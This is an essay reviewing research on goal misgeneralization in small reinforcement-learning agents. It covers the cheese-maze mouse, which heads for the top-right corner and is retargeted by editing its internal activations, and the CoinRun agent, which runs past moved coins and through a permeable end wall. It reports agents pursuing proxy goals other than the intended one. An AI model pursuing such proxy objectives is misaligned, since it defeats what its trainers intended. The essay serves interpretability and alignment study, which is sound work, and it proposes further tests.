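An experimenter can test whether an agent is following something by moving it and seeing whether the agent's destination moves too. Retargetability is how much a single change, such as to the target's position or the network's internal signal for it, redirects the agent while leaving its navigation otherwise intact. Navigation has to stay intact because damage also changes where an agent ends up. When Mini and colleagues added random numbers to the maze network's internal values, the mouse's moves became incoherent, even though the numbers were no larger than those in an edit that cleanly changed its destination.

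A trained policy has no dial for setting its target, as a thermostat does, so the experimenter can either move the target in the level or find and change the numbers inside the network that carry the target's position. Mini and colleagues did both with the cheese maze. Their results are good evidence that the mouse has a movable target when it goes to the cheese, but what it follows when it goes to the corner is less clear.

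### From one square to a large region

When Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse with the cheese always in the top right corner, moving the cheese did not redirect the mouse. Turner, who later examined the same network, reports that it never takes a detour to reach cheese. This is unsurprising, because the mouse could already find the corner from the walls in training and never needed the cheese to find its way.

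Langosco and colleagues also trained maze networks with larger cheese regions, up to 16 squares on a side. As the region grew, the networks did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they still used the location as a guide until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer always earned the reward.

Always going to the corner would often have failed in training. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a course project on the network trained with cheese in the 5 by 5 region, notes that the game always leaves certain squares open. Nine of them fall in that region, so in mazes of 5 by 5 or larger, the cheese was on the corner square at most one time in nine. The network therefore had to respond to the cheese, at least once the mouse was near it. Turner uses this point against the idea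 that training simply selects a goal that earns full reward. Going to the cheese would have earned full reward in every training maze, but the network did not learn only that.

One reader predicted that slightly more varied training would produce a mouse that nearly always found the cheese. Turner replied that even the network trained with cheese placed in a 15 by 15 region sometimes goes to the top right instead of to the cheese, although a region that size covers the whole maze in many cases. He had found only a few videos of this behavior, so it may be rare.

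### How the mouse chooses between cheese and corner

In a maze without loops, the routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner begin the same way and then split. Mini and colleagues call the square where they split the "decision square". If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the mouse doesn't have to choose between routes.

The researchers ran the 5 by 5 network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. They then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Three distances were useful predictors, and the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each increased: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number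 of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without steps to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line to cheese | 81.7% |

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. Mini and colleagues show one maze where the mouse makes a four-square detour to get cheese near the corner, and another where it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

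The mouse's choice therefore depends on the maze in a fairly predictable way, but this is limited evidence that the mouse is pursuing the corner. The regression records only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so the other 28.6% of runs include any that ended somewhere other than the corner. A mouse with a general tendency to move up and right would probably also collect more of the cheese near the corner, because the path to that cheese more often leads up or right.

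### Why straight-line distance matters

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so a reward *n* steps away is worth γⁿ times its full value, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, cheese 10 steps away is worth 35% of its full value, whether it is ten squares down a corridor or just behind a wall. Suppose the mouse gave the cheese and the corner each a fixed value and went to whichever was worth more after discounting. Its choice would then depend only on the number of steps to each. If the mouse is more attracted to cheese behind a wall than to cheese the same number of steps down a corridor, this account is wrong.

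Turner had proposed looking for this effect before the project began, and had asked outside forecasters about it. But the two distances to the cheese usually rise together. Their correlation in these mazes was 0.886, which makes it hard to separate their effects with regression and may even give one of them the wrong sign. A reader, Dan Braun, raised this worry about the team's first report.

Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner replied with a longer analysis. The variance inflation factor, a standard measure of collinearity, was about 4.6 for both distances to the cheese, slightly above the usual warning level of 4. But both distances kept their negative weights when the researchers repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and on 200 random subsets of the measurements. The weights of most other measurements they had tried changed sign often, including that of the distance from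 the decision square to the corner. The first report had included this distance as a fourth factor, but they now attributed its apparent effect to a statistical artifact.

This answers the worry about signs well, but it doesn't establish that straight-line distance to the cheese has its own effect. When Grietzer and Turner analysed a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving that distance out of the regression didn't reduce its accuracy. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 networks with training regions from 3 to 15 squares wide. A longer walk made the cheese less attractive in all 13. A longer straight-line distance did so in nine, had no weight in three and made the cheese slightly more attractive in one.

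Editing mazes by hand gave similar results. When the team lengthened the walk to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse reliably became less likely to take the first step towards it. The team looked only at that first step, so the greater chance of a mistake on a longer walk can't explain the result. Edits that changed the straight-line distance to the cheese were harder to make, and their results were mixed.

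The simple account also doesn't predict the strong effect of the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner, and this is a better argument against it. A slightly more complicated goal might predict that effect. Grietzer and Turner suggest a mouse that gains some value on every step from being near the top right, gains a fixed amount from sharing a square with the cheese, discounts both, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such a mouse would lose little by collecting cheese near the corner and much more by collecting it far away. They doubt that this description would hold up in a numerical test, but they think it is worth testing.

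They themselves favour a description in which training produces several separate tendencies, each stronger in situations like those where it earned reward. Either way, the dispute is about how the mouse chooses between two destinations. Even if it chooses oddly, that would not show that it reaches either one by a fixed movement rule.

### Moving the cheese signal inside the network

About halfway through its layers, the network has turned the image into 128 grids of numbers, called channels. Each grid is 16 by 16, which gives 32,768 numbers in total, called activations. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a part of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found eleven channels whose high values moved with it.

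To check what these channels carry, they ran the network on one maze while replacing the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the mouse's most probable move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere.

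The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something else. The 40% is impressive given that many changes of cheese position shouldn't alter the move, because both positions lie in the same direction from the mouse or the mouse ignores the cheese in both.

A broader measure gave a weaker result. In 30 mazes, the researchers averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square. The average change was 1.26% with copies from randomly chosen mazes and 0.88% with copies from mazes with the cheese in the same place. For eleven other channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Turner had expected a larger gap. But most squares in a maze have only one sensible move, so an average over all of them can hide large changes at the few squares where routes divide.

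In the best-known experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single activation, at a chosen position in channel 55, to +5.5, a strength they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze, but some places were much harder to steer it to than others. Asked about the largest mazes, Turner guessed that editing all eleven channels would steer the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time.

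#### Normalized path probability

To measure this properly, Mini and colleagues used a score called normalized path probability. Take the only direct route from the start to a chosen square, and let *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *pₜ* be the probabilities that the policy assigns to the correct move at each of its *t* steps. The score is their geometric mean:

P = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₜ*)^(1/*t*).

For example, if the four probabilities along a route are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their product is about 0.22 and the score is about 0.68. Without the root, distant squares would score lower simply because they take more moves to reach.

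The researchers removed the cheese from 13 by 13 mazes, targeted each open square in turn and averaged the scores. The average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

These numbers are useful for comparing edits, but they don't measure how often the mouse reaches the target. A policy that chose the correct move with probability 0.647 at every step would complete a 20-step route without a wrong move about once in 6,000 attempts, or about once in 1,400 at 0.695. The real chance of reaching the target is higher, because a mouse that makes a wrong move can still turn back.

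Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

#### Why some places are harder to reach

Retargeting became less successful the farther the target was, in steps along the corridors, from the mouse's route to the top right corner. When the team copied the eleven channels from a maze with cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse still usually went to the top right.

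Even without the edit, the mouse was less likely to go to squares far from its usual route. Compared with that baseline, the edit raised the score at every distance. It therefore has some effect throughout the maze, but often too little to overcome whatever takes the mouse to the corner.

Moving one signal, without changing the walls or weights, sends the mouse along different routes to different places, so the policy is partially retargetable. A rule such as "go up and right, turning at walls" can't explain this because it doesn't use such a signal.

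### Does a cheese signal count as a goal?

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. One reader objected that the channel may only encode the cheese's location, in which case changing it would give the mouse a false belief about that location without changing its goals.

Turner answered that he used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese, and that the channel is included in that part. He added that any motive must eventually consist of simple operations that don't look like motives. A member of the team also replied that the cheese channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so they do more than repeat the same information. The reader accepted that motives must be made of simpler parts, but doubted that changing beliefs would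 be a reliable way to control a more capable agent, whose plans might not follow so directly from its beliefs.

The objection seems largely right about the channel. In a related experiment, the team recorded the network's activations with and without the cheese and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the mouse ran the maze often made it behave just as it did without cheese, but adding the vector did not make it seek cheese more. This is expected if the edit controls whether the network detects cheese at that spot, because detecting it twice makes no difference. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.

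The destination depends on the signal, though, as it does with the light-seeking vehicle, and that is what matters for telling a pursued location from a movement rule. Whether the signal is a belief or a motive makes no difference for this purpose.

The objection limits what the internal edit adds. If setting an activation is much like painting cheese into the image, the edit provides the same sort of evidence as moving the cheese. It is most valuable where there is no object to move, as with the corner.

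### Is the corner a place or a direction?

Retargeting the mouse's corner-seeking would require moving the corner and nothing else. Turner came close to this by editing a maze so that its top right reachable square was higher up. He did so because Peli Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly attracted to the top right when a path leads all the way to the top right of the image. Turner recorded the activations in the edited and original mazes, with the mouse at the start of each, and called the difference the top-right vector.

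Adding this vector made the mouse go to the corner in several mazes where it normally stopped short. In a test of 100 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that the vector made the mouse more likely to turn towards the corner at the decision square.

The vector came from Turner's observation that the top-right square had to be connected to the rest of the maze, and that adding an isolated open square there did not work. This is useful evidence against a movement rule that reacts only to nearby walls, because such a rule can't depend on whether a distant square is connected.

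It is less clear whether the vector encodes a place or a direction. When Turner tried vectors from one maze in another, the mouse in one case didn't quite reach the corner, and he thought the vector acted more like an instruction to "go up and then right". But vectors from small mazes sent the mouse to the middle of larger ones, which is where a small maze's top right corner appears in the image. That fits a vector that encodes a position in the image, since a general push up and right should have taken the mouse farther. Both observations come from a few examples, so neither is strong evidence.

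Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, and Turner doesn't know why. Until someone finds a signal that makes the mouse seek other places instead of the corner, the evidence that the target can be moved is much weaker for the corner than for the cheese.

#### Channels that push the mouse up or right

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined a later stage of the same network, just before it chooses a move. In training-like mazes, high values in channel 121 almost always meant that the way to the cheese led up. In 1,000 mazes where the cheese was outside the training region and the channel was high when the mouse stood at the decision square, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time but usually missed the cheese. Channel 73 showed the same pattern for "right". When it was high, the mouse went right 98% of the time, although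 the cheese was that way in only 33% of the mazes.

In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of runs that reached the cheese from 40% to 52%, which confirmed that the channel affects the mouse's behaviour.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports in a footnote that channel 121, which pushes the mouse up, was high in these mazes only when the way up led to the cheese or the corner. If the channel responded just to an open square above the mouse, it should sometimes have been high when the way up led to a dead end or back to the start. The network also has channels for "left" and "down". The late channels therefore seem more likely to encode the next step of a route than a fixed preference for one direction.

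However, Mini and colleagues show a maze where the mouse settles towards the bottom right and doesn't go on to the top right corner. This fits a pull to the right better than pursuit of the corner.

#### Mazes where the route to the corner leads away from it

The most useful mazes for testing whether the mouse just follows a habit of moving up and right are those where it must move left or down to reach the corner. In a 25 by 25 maze, the corner is 24 squares to the right of the start and 24 up, so if the shortest route takes *L* moves, (*L* − 48)/2 of them are left or down. A 70-move route has 11. A mouse that regularly reaches the corner of large mazes must make many such moves correctly, so a crude up-and-right rule can't fully explain its behavior.

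A milder tendency could still affect its choices. To measure this, an experimenter could remove the cheese, find squares where the route to the corner begins with a move left or down but a move up or right is also open, and count how often the mouse wrongly moves up or right. Neither Turner's post nor the course project reports such a count. The path scores of Mini and colleagues include these squares but average them with all the others on each route.

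Even a perfect result would not distinguish "go to the corner" from "get as far up and right as the maze allows", because the game always leaves the top right corner open and both goals lead to the same square in every training maze. Both are pursued locations in the sense used here. The count could, however, reject a tendency to prefer up and right at each junction, wherever those moves lead.

On the present evidence, the mouse seems to find routes to the corner region, perhaps with some additional pull up and to the right.

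### Pairing two goals at one decision

An agent can become more skilful without becoming more responsive to its goal. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a test in *EVOKE* that distinguishes the two. Their agents are language models that play a text game about household tasks and receive their goals in words. The test gives an agent two different goals in turn, keeping the situation, history and available actions the same. For example, an agent at the checkout in a shopping task should place the order if its goal is to buy now, but return to the cart if its goal is to change the selection.

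Guo and colleagues built 812 such pairs from games the agents had not seen in training. In every pair, no action that helped with one goal helped with the other. An agent passed a pair only if it chose a suitable action under both goals, so an agent that always gives the same answer could get half its decisions right but would pass no pairs. An agent that chooses at random passes 0.3% of pairs.

The researchers counted an error as habitual when the agent chose an action that suited the other goal. Their starting agent, which had learned by imitating successful games, passed 19.5% of the pairs, and more than half of its errors were habitual. Further training on the original goals reduced its invalid actions from 11.9 to 4.2 per game but left its share of correct single decisions at 55.4%. Another agent, trained to rank the same actions under different goals, passed about 47% of the pairs and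 made habitual errors in 6.4% of its decisions.

These results come from language models and are not direct evidence about small maze policies. The design also needs a goal that the experimenter can state, and the maze network isn't given one. The closest equivalent is a pair of images with the same walls and mouse position but different cheese locations, so that the path to the cheese starts upward in one and rightward in the other. The network trained with cheese only in the corner should fail nearly all such pairs when the path to the corner starts in one of those two directions. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, its errors would count as habitual. But a mouse that successfully pursued the corner from every square would make the same errors, so "habitual" here would mean only that the mouse doesn't respond to the cheese.

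To test corner-seeking, the experimenter should compare two mazes rather than two goals. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* did this for the cheese, using two mazes that differed by one wall, which changed the first move from up to right. For the corner, the experimenter would remove the cheese and place the mouse at a junction whose surroundings look the same in both mazes. Closing one distant passage and opening another would make the route to the corner start upward in one maze and downward in the other.

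A mouse that prefers up and right at each junction would go up both times and pass no pairs, while one that finds its way to the corner would change its move. Because the policy has no memory, each pair needs only two images, so an experimenter could test thousands of pairs without running a full episode.

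## CoinRun: the end of the level or a rightward movement rule

CoinRun looks like an easier case than the cheese maze because every level runs from left to right and ends at a wall. There are three main explanations of the trained agent's behaviour. It may be heading for the end wall. It may be going as far right as it can, which also counts as pursuing a location, although that location shifts when the level gets longer. Or it may be following a rule to move right, with local reactions such as jumping over a pit or waiting for an enemy to pass. Only one published experiment, in which the agent could walk through the end wall, does much to distinguish these explanations.

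### What moving the coin showed

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. An earlier version of their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), describes an experiment to measure how much variety in the coin's position was needed to prevent this. They trained more agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. They separately counted failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and failures of objective, in which it missed the coin but reached the end.

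Failures of objective became rarer as training became more varied. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi noted from their graph that placing the coin randomly 2% of the time cut these failures to about a third. He also noticed that failures of capability became more frequent. An agent that dies halfway can't go on to miss the coin and reach the end, so some of the drop in failures of objective may come from agents dying more often.

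Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and an agent with memory. They averaged their results over ten training runs and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes. When the coin was always at the end in training, their agent also ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. When they placed the training coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere, including in the first 80%, where it had never seen one.

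None of this helps separate the three explanations. Placing the coin randomly in a few training levels penalizes running past it equally, whether the agent is heading for the wall or always moves right.

### How many coins the agent collects by accident

An agent that ignores the coin still touches it quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Without a comparison, a reader could mistake this rate for moderate success at pursuing the coin.

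Armstrong and colleagues compared the trained agent with a scripted agent that ignores the screen and picks at random between moving right, jumping to the right and moving right while pressing down. The scripted agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Moving right is therefore enough to explain most of the trained agent's coins.

The remaining gap is 3.63 percentage points. On 50,000 levels, the margin of error for the trained agent's score is only about 0.4 points either way. If the scripted agent also played 50,000 levels, the gap is more than eleven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. (Armstrong and colleagues give the number of levels only for the trained agents. If the scripted agent had played just 1,000, the gap would be a little over two standard errors.)

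The gap is real, but it is not good evidence that the agent is drawn to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent does better simply because it has learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. As an invented example, suppose the scripted agent survives as far as the coin in 74% of levels and touches it in 75% of those, for a score of 55.5%. If the trained agent gets that far in 98.5% of levels but touches the coin in only 60% of them, it scores 59.1%. The trained agent would then score higher despite missing a larger share of the coins it passed.

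The similar scores also don't establish that the trained agent follows the script's rule. An agent that planned a route to the end wall would also pick up many coins on the way. The coin score measures contact with coins, so policies with quite different destinations can have the same score.

#### Making the coin invisible

A better baseline uses the trained agent itself. The experimenter makes the coin invisible but leaves it in place, so the agent can still collect it by touching it, but only by accident. Because the same policy plays with and without a visible coin, its skill at staying alive can't explain a difference in how often it collects the coin, whereas it could in the comparison with the scripted agent.

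With this baseline, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have had a slight influence. Shah and colleagues found almost no influence, since their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the two studies used different algorithms and placed their coins differently, and only Shah and colleagues' agent had a memory.

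Where there is a difference, the obvious explanation is that the agent is weakly attracted to the coin. A coin in an unfamiliar place may also change the timing of the agent's jumps, so that some of them happen to hit it. Either way, an experimenter who wants to know where the agent is going should remove the coin or make it invisible, so that it can't affect the route.

Percentages from different CoinRun studies are not directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the 2022 paper's. One of that paper's authors confirmed that the paper had used a different baseline, and considered their scoring method reasonable.

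#### What individual runs add

Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent that does go for the coin. Their method, ACE, first let the agent explore 50 of the changed levels without any reward. ACE then produced two reward functions that would fit the agent's training, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. After a person picked the coin, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the changed levels, using its own estimate of that reward. After this training, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

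That score is only 16.2 points above the scripted agent's. If pursuing the coin adds so little to the score, the score is an insensitive test for pursuit, and individual runs may be more informative.

In one level, the ordinary trained agent reaches the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, with the coin in view behind the agent. The ACE agent goes back for the coin in the same situation. The ordinary agent's behaviour is strong evidence that it is not pursuing the coin. The behaviour also looks like a movement rule, since "move right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce it. But an agent trying to get as far right as possible might also keep jumping, in case there was a way over the wall.

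In another level, the ordinary agent stays on the left, away from a group of monsters. This refutes the simplest explanation, that the agent moves right whatever it sees. The agent could still be following a rightward movement rule that includes reactions to enemies, or it could be pursuing the end of the level but be unable to get past the monsters.

### A wall the agent could walk through

In the most informative experiment, Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. If the agent had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there or stayed close by, but it walked through all 114 times it reached the wall. If the runs were independent, the true rate of passing through is very probably above 97%.

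Making the wall permeable is a good test because it separates two explanations that had always predicted the same behavior. An ordinary wall stops both an agent whose goal is to be beside it and an agent that would otherwise keep moving. The change leaves the rest of the level, and the agent's usual route through it, as they were. The "go to the wall" explanation was wrong about where the agent ended up every time.

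The goal "get as far right as possible" passes the same test. Letting the agent walk through the wall also moves the rightmost position it can reach from in front of the wall to somewhere beyond it. An agent that pursues that position should therefore keep going, as should one that follows a rightward movement rule. The experiment could not tell the two apart.

The evidence against the wall as the agent's goal also has a weakness. Because training episodes ended at the coin, right beside the wall, the agent never had a reason to learn to stop there, and may have repeated the move that had just brought it to the wall. A goal of reaching the wall once would also fit the result, because such a goal does not determine what the agent does afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues describe the agent's apparent goal in this way, as a reward of 1 when the agent first gets to the right of the level. To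 rule out this goal, an experimenter would have to start the agent on the far side of the wall and see whether it turns back.

### Why the critic preferred the wall

The agent walked away from the spot just in front of the permeable wall, where its critic's estimate of future reward was highest. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's proxy as "move right" and the critic's as "move to wall".

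In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco had not yet drawn this distinction. They plotted the critic's estimate over a single run with a moved coin and found that it rose much more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than when the coin came into view. They concluded that the actor and the critic had both learned to favour the proxy over the coin. This was reasonable, because a preference for the wall and a preference for moving right can't be told apart on an ordinary level. The 2022 paper also compares the critic's estimates on 950 images, so the evidence about the critic no longer depends on one run.

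The disagreement makes sense because the two outputs have to learn different things. The critic has to predict future reward, which depends on how far away the coin is. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these studies, a coin 500 steps away is worth about 61% of its full value, and one 50 steps away about 95%. In training, a visible end wall meant that the coin was very close, so the wall helped predict reward. The actor only has to pick the next move. If the best move is usually to the right whether or not the wall is in view, detecting the wall does little to improve that choice.

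Inferring the agent's goal from the critic alone can mislead an experimenter. Someone who looked only at the critic's estimates would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall and predicted the wrong end point in all 114 cases.

#### Hilton's cautions

Some of the 2021 evidence came from applying tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of what a CoinRun network responds to in its images. In ordinary levels, that network seemed to assign positive value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer received positive value. They also ran the study's published network on these levels, and it too ignored the coin and ran to the end.

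Jacob Hilton, one of the designers of the Procgen games, praised the experiments but raised several problems with this analysis. The published network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the changed levels came from the slightly different Procgen version. The original shows the character's speed as two small grey squares in a corner of the image, and the Procgen version normally leaves them out, so the experimenters had changed more than the coin's position.

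The unfamiliar images could have disrupted the network's detection of coins, so the missing value is weak evidence that it had never valued them. The images didn't stop the network from running to the right, so they matter less for the claims about the run to the end.

Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the changed levels both to choose which of the network's features to examine and to measure how much those features mattered. A coin feature could have kept some influence on the critic but been too weak to be selected. If its influence had fallen, the network might have detected the moved coin less strongly, or detected it as well as before but attached less value to it. Hilton suggested experiments to separate these possibilities. These experiments all concern the coin and the critic, so they would not show whether the actor pursues a place.

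### How the descriptions changed

The names researchers have given this behaviour don't settle the question either. The group that first reported it called it an "action space proxy" in 2021 and "directional" in 2022. The first name suggests that the agent learned to favour a certain action, but Koch and colleagues also write that the coin and a "positional feature" no longer coincided, which describes a place.

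"Directional" is the better term. The agent jumps, dodges and sometimes waits, so it is not repeating a single action, and it doesn't stop where the level used to end. But the term applies both to an agent that ranks positions by how far right they are and to one that follows a rule of moving right.

Other writers still described the agent's behavior in terms of places. Shah and colleagues write that their agent's goal was to reach the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues define the apparent goal as getting to the right of the level, but in a caption they write that the agent "goes right while also avoiding monsters and holes". Rohin Shah, summarizing the 2021 work, writes that the agent learns to move to the right, and in the next sentence that it runs to the rightmost end and jumps.

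Hilton made the most emphatic comment, writing that there was "no doubt" that reaching the end of the level describes the agent's aim better than reaching the coin does. This seems right, but he was not comparing the end with a rightward rule, and he wrote before the permeable-wall result. Quoting him as evidence that the agent pursues a place would therefore be a mistake.

### What the agent can see

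A more basic reason the two explanations are hard to separate in CoinRun is that each image is centred on the agent and shows only the part of the level around it. Cobbe and colleagues designed the game this way. The Procgen version does the same by default, according to its documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*.

Suppose two levels begin identically, but one is twice as long as the other. Near the start, the agent can't see the end of either level, so it receives the same image in both. A memoryless policy must then choose its actions with the same probabilities in both levels, so the position of the end can't affect what the agent does until the end comes into view.

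Most of the agent's run to the right therefore can't depend on where it stands relative to the end of the level. At most, the agent could move right by rule until it sees the end, and then pursue it. In the cheese maze, by contrast, the network sees the whole maze, so the corner's position could affect every move. (The agent of Shah and colleagues had a memory, which could tell it how long it had been running, but even this would not reveal the length of a level it had never seen.)

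Likewise, for a memoryless policy, "get as far right as possible" can only mean taking the visible route that leads farthest right. This still differs from a rule that reacts only to whatever is next to the character, because the agent must compare routes. A test can reveal the difference only if the blocked route and the open one both fit on the screen.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

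The table gives the predictions for the permeable wall and for five further tests that the CoinRun studies described here don't report. The movement rule is "move right, jump if blocked, and avoid enemies", with no response to anything farther away. Every feature that matters to a test should be in view when the agent has to choose. For simplicity, an agent that goes to the wall is assumed to seek it from either side and then stay there.

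| Test | Goes to the end wall | Gets as far right as possible | Follows a rightward rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permeable end wall | Stops at the wall | Walks through | Walks through |
| Dead end requiring retreat | Backs out and goes round | Backs out and goes round | Stays in the dead end |
| Fork with one blocked route | Takes the open route | Takes the open route | Makes the same choice whichever route is blocked |
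| Start beyond the end wall | Turns back to the wall | Moves right | Moves right |
| Mirrored level | Stays at the right-hand wall | Stays at the right-hand wall | Stays at the right-hand wall |
| Permeable copy of the wall in mid-level | Stops at the copy | Walks through | Walks through |

Only the dead end and the fork separate the last two columns. In open ground, an agent that pursues the farthest reachable point to the right behaves the same as one that follows a rule to move right, so moving the start or the wall doesn't distinguish them.

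#### A dead end

The simplest dead end is a tunnel that is closed on the right and open on the left, with the agent inside. To continue, the agent must walk left out of the tunnel, jump onto its roof and run along the top. An agent that follows the rightward rule would keep jumping against the closed end until the 1,000 steps run out. An agent that pursues the rightmost position should walk out to the left.

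If the agent gets out, the experimenter still has to check that this wasn't luck. A suitable control is the same tunnel with the right-hand end open. An agent that responds to the dead end should choose "left" much more often when that end is closed.

If the agent stays in the tunnel, it may be because it has hardly ever had to turn back. Cobbe and colleagues mention retracing steps only for CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins scattered over a larger level, for which they gave the agent a memory. Before running this test, an experimenter should check the level-generation code to see whether any ordinary levels require the agent to go left, and count how often the trained policy does so successfully.

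The agents trained with some randomly placed coins would be a useful comparison because they have the same kind of network. The experimenter could put a coin on the roof of the tunnel, in view of the agent inside. If an agent that reliably pursues coins can't get out to reach it, the tunnel is probably too hard for this kind of network, and we could learn little from the original agent's failure there.

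#### A fork

A fork avoids this difficulty because the agent never has to move left. The path splits into an upper and a lower route, both leading right. A solid wall a short way past the fork blocks only the lower route in one version and only the upper route in the other. Everything next to the agent at the fork looks the same in both versions.

An agent that compares the routes should change its choice between the two versions, while one that reacts only to its immediate surroundings should make the same choice in both and get stuck in one. The experimenter should count a pair as passed only if the agent chooses correctly in both versions, as with the paired mazes suggested for the corner-seeking mouse. Varying the distance to the block would also help, because an agent that had learned to jump whenever it sees a wall a few squares ahead could pass some pairs without comparing the routes.

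#### A start beyond the wall

In this test, the experimenter extends the level past the old end wall, makes the wall permeable and starts the agent on the far side. This would repair the weakness in the evidence against the wall as the goal, because the agent hasn't yet been to the wall in that episode. If its goal is to reach the wall once, it should turn back. If it runs right instead, that version fails too, provided that the agent can recognize the wall from behind. A wall that looks the same from both sides could address this concern.

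#### A mirrored level

Mirroring the level does almost nothing to separate the three explanations, because all three predict that the agent will stay where it is. In a mirrored level the agent starts at the far right, beside a wall that faces left, as the end wall did in training. An agent that goes to such a wall, or that gets as far right as possible, is already there, and an agent that follows the rightward rule stays pressed against the wall.

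The test could also reveal something the table leaves out. If the agent ran left, it might have learned to go to whichever end is farther from its start, or to follow some feature of the level that points towards the coin. Either would be surprising and would count against all three explanations.

#### A moved wall

A solid wall moved farther right makes the level longer, and one moved left makes it shorter. In both cases, all three explanations predict that the agent will end up against the wall. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to put the wall somewhere the agent can get past it, such as halfway along the level with open ground beyond. This largely repeats the permeable-wall test, but it also checks whether the agent was responding to the wall itself or to some other feature of the end of the level.

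#### Running the tests

These tests need changes to the game but no new training. *Procgen Benchmark* explains that researchers can edit the games when they install them from source, and that the code specific to each game is often under 300 lines. They can also save and reload a game's complete state, which lets them run many trials from the same position.

Saving the complete state matters in CoinRun because the Procgen version doesn't normally show the character's speed. Langosco and colleagues gave their policy no memory or recent images, so with the default settings it can't tell a running character from a standing one in the same position. It would press the same buttons either way, but the running character might clear a pit that the standing one falls into. An experimenter who restored only the character's position could mistake a change in speed for a change in where the policy was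 trying to go.

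## From recorded runs to a verdict

Each test produces a set of recorded runs, and usually some fit one explanation and some fit another. An experimenter can weigh all the runs together by calculating how probable the recorded actions are under each explanation.

### One retreat from a dead end

The dead end at (4,4) in the 7 by 7 grid has walls above it and to its right. Suppose an agent pursuing (7,7) steps left or down from there with probability 0.45 each, and pushes against a wall with probability 0.1. An agent following the rule "right if free, otherwise up" pushes against a wall with probability 0.9, and steps left or down by mistake with probability 0.05 each.

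A step left has a probability of 0.45 if the agent is pursuing a location and 0.05 if it is following a movement rule, so the step favours the pursued location by 9 to 1. These ratios multiply when the observations are independent, so three steps left favour the pursued location by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. A push against a wall favours the movement rule by 9 to 1, which cancels one step left.

These ratios measure only the evidence. Someone who initially thought the movement rule 20 times as likely as the pursued location would still favour the rule by about 2 to 1 after one retreat, but would favour the pursued location by about 36 to 1 after three.

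The 5% allowance for mistakes also matters, because a single accidental step to the left would refute a movement rule that allowed none. The experimenter should choose such numbers before seeing the runs, or average over a range of them.

### Why repeated runs add so little

Multiplying is valid only if the observations are independent, and repeated runs at the same dead end may not be. A policy that follows the movement rule almost everywhere might still respond oddly to this one image, choosing "left" with probability 0.99. A hundred runs would then give about 99 retreats, and multiplying would give odds of more than 10⁹⁰ to 1. But the runs would all reflect the same oddity, so together they would provide little more evidence than a single run.

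To get close to 729 to 1, the experimenter needs three dead ends in layouts that look different. If the policy is memoryless, they can skip the repeats and read the action probabilities directly, as described earlier.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) also treats each simulated agent as one unit in its significance tests, so repeated episodes from the same agent don't count as separate evidence.

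### Agents and devices

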